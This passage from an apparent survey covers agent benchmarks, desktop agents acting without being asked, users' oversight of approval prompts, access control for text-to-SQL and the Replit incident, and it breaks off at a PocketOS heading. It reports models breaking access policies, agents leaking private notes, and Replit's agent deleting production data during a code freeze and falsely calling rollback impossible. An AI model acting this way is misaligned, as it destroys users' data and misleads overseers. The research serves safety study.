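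Tests of desktop agents have similar faults. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 verdicts of failure and found that 23 (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had succeeded, but the checker marked it as failing. In the other seven the task itself was broken, for instance because a website had changed or required visitors to prove they were human.

### Scores in 2026

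The best models now complete nearly all of the older customer-service tasks. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 98.9% for GPT-5.4. Scores this high no longer separate the best models, and the few remaining failures may be due to faults in the tasks.

Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, corrected many of the older tasks and added a much harder set of banking tasks. The agent has to find the relevant rules in 698 documents, some of which mention tools that do not appear in its list. To handle a disputed payment, it may have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. Sierra reports that GPT-5.2, the best model at the time, completed 25.5% of the tasks on the first attempt and had a pass^4 of 9.3%. When the researchers gave models the right documents, the best result was still about 40%, so searching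 was only part of the difficulty.

Scores doubled over the next nine months. At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The best agent still failed almost half of the tasks. The page doesn't report pass^k, but according to a summary by ZenML, in May GPT-5.5 scored 37.4% on single attempts and 20.6% when it had to succeed four times in a row.

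Spoken requests cause additional errors. In Sierra's tests of voice assistants, the best text models without extended reasoning completed about 54% of tasks. Voice assistants completed 31% to 51% with clear audio, and 26% to 38% with background noise, interruptions and bad connections. Mishearing one letter of a name or email address often stopped the assistant from verifying the customer, which made every later step fail.

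A task score does not measure how much harm the failures did, so Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to check the airline conversations for violations such as unauthorised changes and missing identity checks. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The newest models committed far fewer violations than older ones, and most were not severe. The most accurate agent on Princeton's page for the original tasks broke a rule in only about 5% of tasks, the lowest rate on the page, yet its violations were the most severe on average. That average comes from few cases, judged by a language model, so it is weak evidence about that agent, but it is a reason to measure the severity of violations as well as their number.

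Companies also increasingly use AI to build these assistants. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a business's records, its existing software and a simulated client, and had them build a complete customer-service agent. The coding agents searched the records superficially, hardly consulted the client and tended to deliver the first design that ran. If a coding agent overlooks a rule while building the assistant, the assistant may lack that rule in every later conversation with a customer.

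### Unrequested actions on a desktop

An agent that controls a desktop can open any program and click any button, so it has many more ways to do something the user did not want than a customer-service agent, which can use only the tools it has been given. Shayegani and colleagues studied this with BLIND-ACT, a benchmark of 90 tasks on a virtual computer. It has 30 tasks for each of three problems: harmful content or private information that the agent should notice, missing details, and contradictory or impossible goals.

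They tested nine models, with up to 15 steps per task. A language model judged whether each agent had set out to do the undesirable thing and whether it had fully carried it out:

| Problem in the task | Set out to do it | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or private context | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Missing details | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible goal | 87.4% | 28.9% |
| All tasks | 80.8% | 41.3% |

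The low figure for impossible goals does not show caution, because nearly half of those tasks could not be completed. Small models also looked safer than they were. Llama-3.2-11B set out to take an undesirable action in 88.8% of tasks but completed it in only 17.7%, mostly because it was not capable enough. Claude Opus 4 set out to do so least often, in 63.3% of tasks, compared with 85.5% for GPT-5. Instructions to consider safety and context, or to stop and reflect before each action, reduced the risk, but it remained considerable.

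These percentages do not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the tasks to provoke this behaviour and refined them in trial runs until they did so reliably. The judge also overcounted slightly. In a check of 48 runs by GPT-4.1, it flagged every case that people had identified, but about one in eleven of the cases it flagged was wrong. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

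*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) distinguishes an agent's mistakes, such as understanding the request but clicking in the wrong place, from "unintended behavior", in which the agent takes a series of purposeful steps towards a harmful result although neither the user nor anything on the screen was malicious. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) introduces a set of tasks with harmless instructions in which the danger becomes visible only along the way. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the task after the danger had become visible.

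The harm can be ordinary. In one BLIND-ACT task, a user wanted to share the notes for a meeting agenda with colleagues. The document also contained private notes, and the agent sent the whole document. A test that checked only whether the colleagues received the agenda would have recorded a success.

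## Whether users notice mistakes, 2023 to 2026

Many safeguards rely on a person to catch errors. RENDEZVOUS waited for the user to confirm its restatement, and many coding agents ask before they run a command. These safeguards fail if the person doesn't notice the mistake, as when the simulated customer in τ-bench approved the wrong lamp. Since 2023, researchers have tested how often real people notice.

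### Authors named Adam

Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 20 people who knew SQL the same 12 questions from BIRD. Ten used a commercial interface built on GPT-4o, which displayed its SQL and let them edit it before running it. The other ten wrote SQL by hand. One question was how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people using the interface submitted a query that looked for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted Abigail, Ansel and Douglas Adams and returned 39 instead of 21.

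An interface could give the user a chance to catch this mistake in several ways:

| Form of checking | What the user might see |
|---|---|
| The SQL | `WHERE author_name LIKE '%Adam%'` |
| A restatement | "The number of authors whose name contains Adam" |
| A step-by-step explanation | "Take the authors. Keep those whose name contains Adam. Count them." |
| Sample results | Five of the matching names |
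| Several readings | "Names that start with Adam: 21. Names that contain Adam: 39." |

A request for approval adds a yes-or-no decision to any of these, and matters most before a write.

The SQL helps only users who know that the percent signs stand for any text. The restatement is accurate, but users still have to think of the surname Adams to notice the mistake. Sample results take less thought to check. Since 18 of the 39 names are wrong, a random sample of five has about a 96% chance of including at least one wrong name. If only one name were wrong, the chance would be 13%. A sample of results also can't reveal rows that the query wrongly left out.

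People using the interface answered 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for those writing SQL. With so few participants, the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and part of it came from one session in which the system timed out on 11 of the 12 questions. The interface cut the time per question by 31%, so both groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour. Of the interface group's 65 wrong answers, 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result, as did 26 of the SQL group's 43 wrong answers.

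Participants' positive remarks while working did not reliably predict whether their answers were right, though only 11 recordings were clear enough to analyse. People also differ in how much they check. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) watched 16 people correct complex queries with and without a language model. They trusted the model but varied widely in how much of the work they gave it.

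### Repairing a wrong query

The least encouraging test of explanations came from Ning, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, an extended version of a 2023 paper. They gave 26 people, from novices to experienced SQL users, queries that translation models had got wrong. Participants had 45 minutes to repair as many as they could, with a different kind of help from one query to the next:

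| Help available | Queries repaired correctly | Participants who ranked it most useful |
|---|---|---|
| None, only editing the SQL | 55% | 7 |
| Step-by-step explanation with partial results (DIY) | 56% | 13 |
| Diagram of the query (SQLVis) | 60% | 5 |
| Conversation with a chatbot (MISP) | 53% | 1 |

The differences in accuracy could easily have been due to chance. On hard queries, participants succeeded only about 30% of the time. Half of them still considered the step-by-step explanation the most useful, and nobody ranked it last. Participants said it was more helpful for finding errors than for repairing them, because its drop-down menus could replace a column or value but not add a missing clause. The chatbot sometimes introduced new errors. When one participant asked it to change a column in the output, it also changed the column used in the join.

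*Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes STEPS, a system in which the user corrects a faulty step by rewriting its description, and the software regenerates only that part of the SQL. The researchers compared it with two other tools, DIY and MISP, in a study of 24 people, ten of whom had never used SQL. Participants had ten minutes with each tool to complete eight tasks. With STEPS they completed 6.7 on average, and 86% of those were correct. The figures were 5.4 tasks and 68% for DIY, and 3.0 tasks and 57% for MISP. SQL experts did no better with STEPS than beginners.

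These results conflict with those of Ning and colleagues less than they seem to. STEPS offered a better way to make repairs, and participants could not edit the SQL themselves, so the study did not compare explanations with plain SQL. Every starting query in Ning's study was also wrong, so a person who accepted everything would have scored zero, whereas in a later study of a similar tool the first query was already right in about half of the tasks.

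Tian and colleagues also simulated a perfect user who spots every error and describes the correction clearly. With this user, STEPS reached 97.9%, against 86% with real people. The tests differed too much for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that human oversights limit how much even a good explanation helps.

### Accuracy and confidence

The later tool, SQLucid, added two features to these editable explanations. Pointing at a column's name highlights the column in the database, and clicking on a step displays the data as they stand after it. *SQLucid* (2024) reports a comparison with 30 people, half of whom had never used SQL:

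| Tool | Completed tasks that were correct | Average confidence, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| MISP | 56% | 3.79 |
| DIY | 67% | 5.29 |
| SQLucid | 85% | 6.42 |

Here participants' confidence rose with accuracy, but they still accepted wrong queries. Among the tasks they considered finished, the query was wrong in 44% with MISP, 33% with DIY and 15% with SQLucid.

A smaller experiment with eight people compared SQLucid's written explanation alone with the full system, which adds highlighting and partial results. Accuracy was 81.6% with the explanation alone and 84.3% with the full system, so the explanation probably accounts for most of SQLucid's gain in accuracy. With the full system, participants were significantly more confident and completed 6.4 tasks instead of 4.9. Because the added features increased confidence but barely improved accuracy, a company that judged them by user surveys would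 overestimate how many errors they catch.

When the paper's first author, who knew both the tool and databases, completed 100 tasks, 11 still failed, five of them through misunderstanding. In one, the query looked for people whose citizenship was "French", while the database stored "France". An explanation such as "keep the people whose citizenship is French" sounds correct despite this mismatch.

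Wrong queries were common in all these studies, so none of them tested what happens when mistakes are rare. Someone who uses a translator that is right 95% of the time may accept dozens of good answers before a bad one appears, and will probably be checking less carefully by then.

### Several readings side by side

Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2026), in *PleaSQLarify*, tried showing users the alternatives. Their program has GPT-4o write about 50 queries for one question and groups those with similar results. It then asks about the difference between queries that would narrow the choice most. It measures the uncertainty over readings with probabilities pᵢ as

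H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and picks the question with the largest expected reduction in H. With eight equally likely readings, H is 3 bits. A yes-or-no question that splits them four and four removes 1 bit. One that separates a single reading from the other seven removes only 0.54 bits on average.

Twelve computer science students and professionals, all with some knowledge of SQL, worked on five ambiguous questions about films. Four said they had not noticed an ambiguity until they saw the alternatives. One realised only while exploring that "lasting 2 hours" could mean exactly two hours or longer. People cannot correct a misreading if they don't know a second reading exists.

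The study is much weaker evidence that users end up with the right query. The 84.4% completion rate includes partial solutions, and the study had no control group. Seven of the 12 participants could not find their original interpretation of at least one question. After the researchers prompted them to consider alternatives, they settled on a different query that satisfied them. That may be fine when someone is exploring data, but before a deletion it could mean approving something they had not set out to do. Participants could also choose only from what GPT-4o had proposed, and one described the process as "validating more, rather than being in control".

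### Approval prompts

Users usually check an agent's work by answering prompts that ask permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high rate alone does not prove carelessness, since a careful user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe.

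Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had little to lose in an artificial environment, and a developer might check a command more carefully if it were aimed at a production database. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in justifying its product. But low stakes alone do not easily explain the decline over a session, which also fits older research. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies of phone permissions and browser warnings in which people's attention was limited and fell further with repeated exposure, an effect known as habituation.

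Some users turn off approval prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists user review as a contributing factor in 105 of 290 reports of agents' problems with files. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

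Clearer prompts seem to help, but not enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount or recipient.

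People who approved every action separately blocked 59.6% of the overreach. That is far more than in Anthropic's experiment, but the sessions were short and the tasks quite different. Nearly everyone allowed the assistant to call the airport, which some may have welcomed. This group still approved about a third of the other overreaching actions.

A second group saw prompts only for actions that a language model had flagged. The model flagged all seven cases of overreach, yet participants approved 46% of them. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the first group's, mainly because they chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

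### Fewer prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic classifier the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. The classifier, a language model, reviews each risky action, and if it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In the experiment with the testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It let 116 through, and the testers caught six of those. Adding the testers' review to the classifier would therefore have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point. In an earlier evaluation, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

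Another approach is to ask for permission only when an action goes beyond what the user has already accepted. ConLeash, the system in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), compares each tool call with earlier permissions by the data's source, destination and sensitivity, and by whether the call reads, writes, deletes or runs a program. The call proceeds without a prompt only if a permission covers all four. A user who has allowed reading in a project folder would not get a prompt when the agent read another file there, but would get one if it tried to upload the file. ConLeash made the right decision at 98.7% of steps in test sequences with one tool server and 95.7% with several, though a language model generated those sequences.

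The case for keeping a person involved is that only the user knows what they meant. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely changes of mind, but people evidently engage when a decision is large enough to interest them. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

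The argument against frequent prompts is that they use up the attention this review needs. Both arguments can be right, and together they favour asking rarely, about actions with serious consequences. Asking less often may not help much, though, since participants in Yan's second group saw ten prompts instead of 18 and were no more careful. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, recommend making it clearer whether an action can be reversed. They also advise against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

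### An independent check

A plain-language restatement can repeat a misreading if the same model writes both the command and the restatement. For example, a model that has not detected the ambiguity in "last month" may write a command for the past 30 days and repeat the phrase to the shop manager without giving the dates.

STEPS and SQLucid avoid this problem by using fixed rules to translate the SQL into English. Every condition in the query produces a phrase, so the explanation must include the actual dates. The rules guarantee that the explanation matches the query, but the user still has to compare it with what they wanted.

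A second model is not a fully independent check on the first. In the ABISS tests, models that answered ambiguous questions without asking for clarification mostly chose the same interpretation. Anthropic's classifier gains some independence because it receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so a misleading explanation cannot lead it to approve a bad action.

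Because of this restriction, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a particular job number, the classifier cannot tell whether the number came from a search or the agent invented it. The classifier was supposed to catch misreadings of the user, but in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it misread the user itself, recognising the danger but wrongly concluding that the user had consented to it.

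An independent check therefore has to compare the command's actual effect with a sufficiently precise statement of what the user wants, and neither can come from the translating model. For a deletion, the database can show the effect by listing the rows before it removes them. The user has to supply the statement, and its details determine whether the check catches the mistake. An expected row count would not have stopped the 30-day deletion, but if the manager had said that nothing after 30 November should be deleted, ordinary software could have stopped the command at the order from 3 December.

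## Permissions and narrower interfaces, 2025 to 2026

A database applies its permissions to all SQL it receives, whether a person or a language model wrote it, so they work even if nobody reads the query.

### Roles, columns and rows

Most organisations attach permissions to roles, such as sales analyst or HR administrator, and then give each person a role. Under this role-based access control, a role should have only the access its work requires, a principle known as least privilege. In PostgreSQL, the shop could set up an analyst like this:

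```sql
CREATE ROLE sales_analyst;
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO sales_analyst;
GRANT SELECT (customer_id) ON customers TO sales_analyst;
```

The analyst can read the whole orders table but only the customer numbers in the customers table, so a query for Marsh's name fails. The role also has no permission to insert, update or delete.

Row rules narrow access further. This one hides paid orders from the analyst:

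```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY unpaid_only ON orders
  FOR SELECT TO sales_analyst
  USING (status = 'unpaid');
```

A query that uses a forbidden column produces an error, but a query on a table with hidden rows runs without them. An analyst who asks for the total value of all orders gets 160 instead of 220, with no sign that the paid order is missing. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that some databases also mask forbidden values silently, which makes problems hard to trace. An interface should therefore tell users when a total covers only the rows they may see.

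These rules do little if everyone's requests go through one shared account. That account needs the combined permissions of all its users, so the interface has to enforce each person's limits itself.

*GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) gives an example from car retail. The manager of the West region asked for last month's service revenue. A model given only the schema wrote a valid query without a regional limit, so the result covered every region. The prompt included the manager's identity but not what the manager was allowed to see.

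Running each request under the user's own role is safer. If the interface does this by switching roles on a shared connection, it must also stop the generated SQL from switching back.

### Correct queries that the database rejects

Database permissions can block a forbidden query, but the user still needs a useful reply. The benchmark by Fei and colleagues, from July 2026, tests whether a text-to-SQL system can work within a user's permissions. In their main example, a sales analyst asks which departments have the highest average sales revenue per employee. Suppose the model writes a correct query:

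```sql
SELECT department,
       SUM(amount) / COUNT(DISTINCT emp_id) AS revenue_per_employee
FROM employees
LEFT JOIN sales USING (emp_id)
GROUP BY department;
```

The analyst is allowed to read the sales table but not employees' identifiers or departments, so the database rejects the query, even though an ordinary benchmark would mark it correct. The rejection protects the data, but the analyst can't tell whether the question is off limits or a different query could have answered it.

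The benchmark describes each permission as a table, a column and an operation. If R is the reference query and Π is the set of permissions that the role has, the correct decision is to allow the request when

Perm(R) ⊆ Π

In other words, the role must have every permission that the reference query needs. Otherwise the system should refuse.

Fei and colleagues applied this rule to questions from Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench. A language model invented plausible roles for each of 53 databases, and four people with database expertise reviewed them. Pairing the questions with the roles gave 21,502 instances. The models received the role's policy in the prompt. This table shows how often some of them broke it:

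| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, coding version | 33.6% | 49.9% | 45.2% |
| Snowflake-R1-7B | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |
| *Requests that the role forbids* | *47%* | *65%* | *76%* |

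A model that never refused would score about the same as the last row, or lower. The specialist text-to-SQL model Snowflake-R1-7B never refused, so stating the policy in its prompt had almost no effect. Without access rules, it scored higher than GPT-5 on Spider (78.1% against 74.4%), and a company choosing by accuracy alone would have picked it. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may follow policies better.

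The violation rate overstates how much data would leak because it includes queries that used only permitted columns when the model should have refused. GPT-5-mini averaged about 194 violations per run on BIRD, and about 126 of them were such queries. These would have disclosed nothing forbidden, but they would have answered a different question from the one the user asked.

The labels also inherit mistakes from the reference queries. If a reference query reads a forbidden column unnecessarily, the benchmark labels the question as one to refuse, even though another query could answer it without that column. Jin and colleagues found many faulty reference queries in BIRD, so some of these labels are probably wrong.

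A model's final output sometimes contradicts its own correct reasoning. In one case, a user asked to mark certain audits as overdue, which the user's role did not permit. Snowflake-R1-7B's reasoning identified the request as an update, but the model then wrote a SELECT query that listed the audits. Fei and colleagues report, without giving a count, that models often conclude in their reasoning that they should refuse and then write SQL anyway. They suggest that training to complete tasks may outweigh the decision to refuse. A log of a model's reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the model obeyed the policy.

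### Filtered schemas, examples and fine-tuning

On BIRD, removing forbidden columns from the schema given to the model reduced the violation rate of DeepSeek's coding version from 50% to 40% but raised GPT-5-mini's from 13% to 27%. A model given the full schema can detect that a question needs a forbidden column and refuse, but if the column has been removed, it may not detect that anything is missing. For example, if the salary column is hidden, an employee who asks for the best-paid staff might get a list sorted by job grade.

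Filtering reduced real disclosure. Queries that would have returned a correct but forbidden answer fell from 329 to 54 for DeepSeek and from 43 to 30 for GPT-5-mini. However, GPT-5-mini's queries that violated permissions but would have returned a wrong answer rose from 151 to 380. Filtering works best if the interface also notifies the model that some columns are withheld.

On LiveSQLBench, adding worked examples to the prompt helped Gemma 3 27B slightly, hurt DeepSeek's coding model and made little difference to GPT-5-mini.

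Fine-tuning on allowed and forbidden requests had a larger effect, but much of it came from the model refusing more often. For Llama3-SQLCoder-8B on Spider, violations fell from 50% to under 6%, while wrongful refusals rose from zero to 20% of all requests. The share of allowed requests answered correctly fell from 61% to 45%.

An earlier paper, *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, October 2025), gave each database four roles, ranging from full access to only a few harmless tables. In one design, a single model decided whether to answer and wrote the SQL. In another, one model wrote the SQL and a second checked it against the policy. With GPT-4o-mini in both positions, adding the second model raised the share of forbidden requests refused from 71% to 86% on Spider and from 76% to 95% on BIRD, but 22% of the two-model system's refusals on BIRD were wrong.

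Long policies made every design less reliable. The F1 score for refusals combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of forbidden requests that were refused. For the two-model design, it fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones. A fine-tuned Mistral model scored 0.93 on Spider, which it was trained on, but only 0.66 on BIRD.

Using a language model for this check is odd, because ordinary software can list the tables and columns in a query and compare them with a policy. Both research teams used such software to label their data. A model is more useful for finding a permitted query that still answers the question, or for explaining a refusal.

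Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL*, enforce the access policy while the model writes the query. The policy can depend on how the query uses a column, for example by allowing average salaries but not individual ones. Their system, PCC-SQL, tracks the model's position in the SQL and removes any column that the policy forbids there from the possible next words. If no permitted column remains, it refuses.

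PCC-SQL produced no violations with three open models on the types of SQL it supports. It often found a permitted alternative, such as an average in place of a list of salaries. But it needs access to the model's word probabilities, which rules out many commercial models. It also lowered the accuracy of the two smaller models by 5 to 18 points. Its guarantee covers only the form of the query, so a permitted query for a group's average salary can still reveal one person's salary if the group has only one member.

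### Permitted answers that reveal a forbidden one

Inference leakage occurs when permitted answers together reveal a forbidden one. Fei and colleagues give the example of a role that may not read salaries but may read hourly wages and hours worked. With invented figures, the calculation is simple:

| Request | Decision | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Brown's salary for November | Refused | None |
| Brown's hourly wage | Allowed | 22 |
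| Brown's hours in November | Allowed | 160 |

The user multiplies 22 by 160 and gets 3,520, the figure that the database had blocked. Both queries follow the column rules, and the role-based benchmark would count them as compliant. The administrator could block access to one of the two columns, but a supervisor may need the hours column to plan shifts and the wage column to prepare quotes. The tax example in the tests of data agents had the same structure but used subtraction instead of multiplication.

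*SAFENLIDB* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to look for such combinations. The model receives the schema, the new question, the earlier questions and queries, and a privacy rule in plain language. One rule forbids access to the names of students with learning disabilities. A list of all students and a list of those without learning disabilities each look harmless, but comparing them reveals the protected names.

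The researchers had a language model generate about 29,000 short conversations, some safe and some covering nine kinds of attack. Each included written reasoning about privacy, followed by reasoning about the SQL. The model trained on these conversations then wrote eight answers to each example. Software paired an answer that was right on both privacy and SQL with one that contained a mistake, and further training made the model more likely to give the better answer. If the worse answer was wrong only on privacy or only on SQL, the software replaced its correct part with the matching part of the better answer. The paired answers then differed only in the part with the mistake, so the model did not learn to prefer one correct explanation over another.

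| Share of correct safety decisions | ShieldSQL | SecureSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before training | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.1% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3 8B with SAFENLIDB | 84.6% | 64.4% |

Beating GPT-4o is impressive for such a small model. But the researchers built ShieldSQL with the same method as the training data, so the lower SecureSQL result is a better guide to unfamiliar cases. The trained model still made the wrong decision on SecureSQL more than a third of the time. Any check of this kind also depends on a complete history, so two colleagues could get past it by each asking one question and comparing answers.

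Differential privacy, an older method that adds controlled noise to results, can limit what users infer but makes answers less exact. For very sensitive data, keeping the relevant columns out of the interface is more dependable than relying on a model to detect every revealing combination.

### Whether a model should write SQL at all

*Considering NL2SQL?* (2026), an article from Microsoft's Azure SQL team, argues against letting agents run any SQL they write on production databases. Security rules can largely prevent a dropped table, it says, but not a wrong answer from a permitted query. The author would prefer the dropped table, because "at least then we could see the problem". The article adds that the same question can produce a different query each time, that developers cannot test every possible query in advance, and that one badly written query can slow down a shared database. It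 also calls review by users unrealistic, since few users know both SQL and the data.

Microsoft's alternative is its own product, SQL MCP Server. A developer chooses which tables, views and stored procedures to offer, describes them, and sets what each role may do with them. The model fills in a structured request, and ordinary software builds the SQL. For the shop, a request might look like this:

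```json
{
  "entity": "UnpaidOrders",
  "select": "order_id,amount",
  "filter": "customer_id eq 9",
  "first": 5
}
```

The software would turn it into:

```sql
SELECT TOP (5) [order_id], [amount]
FROM [dbo].[UnpaidOrders]
WHERE [customer_id] = @param0;
```

This brings back the placeholder that protects websites from SQL injection. The same structured request always produces the same SQL, so developers can test it. But the model still has to turn the user's words into the request and can put in the wrong customer number, so Microsoft's criticism of unpredictable models also applies to part of its own design.

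A semantic layer gives the model more freedom. It is a set of approved business definitions that links the user's terms to the tables. It might define "revenue" as the sum of paid orders and specify how orders join to customers. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In one, software compiles the definitions into SQL. In the other, they are a document in the model's prompt, and the model may misapply them.

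Employees of Cube tested the document form on 100 retail questions. Adding four kilobytes of definitions raised the accuracy of three leading models from 46–51% to about 68%, which still left almost a third of the answers wrong. Cube sells semantic layers, but the comparison was fair in that each model answered the same questions with and without the document.

A document of definitions also does nothing to limit access unless it includes the access rules. Pillai compared four set-ups, all using Claude Opus 4.8, on 100 questions about invented car dealers:

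| What the model received | Broke access rules | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| The schema | 78% | 0% |
| Selected parts of the schema | 53% | 0% |
| Exact business definitions | 35% | 50% |
| Definitions and access rules, with checks before running | 0% | 95% |

The model wasn't given the access rules in the first three set-ups, so the violations there don't show that it disobeyed them. Some may not have been leaks, because the security check also failed queries that lacked a filter for active dealers. The zero in the last row is partly due to Pillai using the same checks to correct the queries and to score them. Still, a version with real vehicle-safety data and separately written reference queries gave similar results, with violations in 33% of cases with definitions alone and none with the checks.

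The checks also held with three other models, including the much weaker Llama 3.3 70B. On a set of difficult questions, Llama broke no access rules but got only 25% of the results right. Even Claude Opus 4.8 invented a formula for "year-over-year change" in all three runs, although the approved definitions contained no such measure. On the dealer questions, the full system used about five times as many tokens as the schema-only version and took 1.3 times as long.

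### The case for free queries

Free SQL can answer questions that nobody planned for. dbt Labs (2026), another company that sells a semantic layer, tested both approaches on 11 insurance questions, asking each one 20 times. Three of the questions needed joins that its layer could not express. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports that the layer scored 72.7% overall and free SQL 64.5%. The layer's score equals eight out of 11, so it answered every question within its scope correctly. dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* confirms that the layer scored zero on the other three, whichever model it used.

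Reorganising the tables made those questions answerable. Rumiantsau and Fokeev report that GPT-5.3-Codex then scored 100% with the layer and 84.1% with free SQL, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 98.2% and 90.0%. Eleven questions are too few to predict how either method would perform at another company. How the methods failed matters more here than their scores. The layer usually reported that it could not answer, while free SQL usually returned a wrong number as if it were correct. Like PRECISE in 2003, the layer is meant to decline rather than guess, but its rules are in a company's definitions instead of a lexicon.

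The best systems still use free SQL. QUVI, which led the Spider 2.0 rankings in February 2026, uses a semantic layer to find definitions and draft queries. But the layer can join only directly linked tables and cannot express every query, so the model usually writes the final SQL itself (*What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, 2026). Microsoft also accepts free SQL for developers working on test databases and for exploring data, provided that people treat the results as leads to investigate.

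| Design | What it prevents | What it gives up | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed operations | Any command the developers did not provide | Requests they did not foresee | The right operation on the wrong record |
| Semantic layer compiled by software | Invented formulas and unapproved joins | Questions outside the definitions | The wrong measure or filter, or a faulty definition that affects every report |
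| Free SQL under the user's own role | Direct access beyond the user's permissions | Very little | Any misreading that produces a permitted query |

A company can use different designs for different users. An analyst who can read SQL could run free-form queries on a read-only copy of the data, while managers get their regular figures from a semantic layer. Fixed operations suit write requests best, because the changes people make vary far less than the questions they ask, and a wrong change does more harm than a wrong answer.

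A well-designed operation can also rule out a misreading. If the shop's only tool for clearing unpaid orders takes a calendar month, the request to delete last month's unpaid orders becomes:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_unpaid_orders",
  "arguments": { "month": "2026-11" }
}
```

The model could still enter the wrong month, but it cannot specify the past 30 days. A manager who does want to clear that period will have to ask a developer for another tool.

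## Agents that destroyed live data, 2025 to 2026

Coding agents have far more freedom than the shop's tool for clearing unpaid orders, which can delete only one month's unpaid orders. When a developer asks for a change to an application, the agent runs whatever commands seem likely to produce it, sometimes using access keys it finds on the developer's computer. Since 2025, several developers have reported that a coding agent destroyed a live database or a folder of work. In the four cases below, nobody had asked the agent to delete live data.

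### Replit, July 2025

Replit's agent builds and runs applications from requests in plain English. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using the agent when it deleted the production database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so the agent should not have changed anything. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also disregarded an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

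When asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the disaster 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware. Such replies are poor evidence of the cause, because a language model generates them afterwards, as it does any other text, and they may not match what led to the command.

The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Vanlightly, a software engineer, recounts that Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up the answer or lacked information about the recovery options. If he had believed it, he could have lost the data permanently.

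Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development, the area for building and testing, had deleted data from production. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered a refund. Replit then began to separate development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan.

### PocketOS, April 2026

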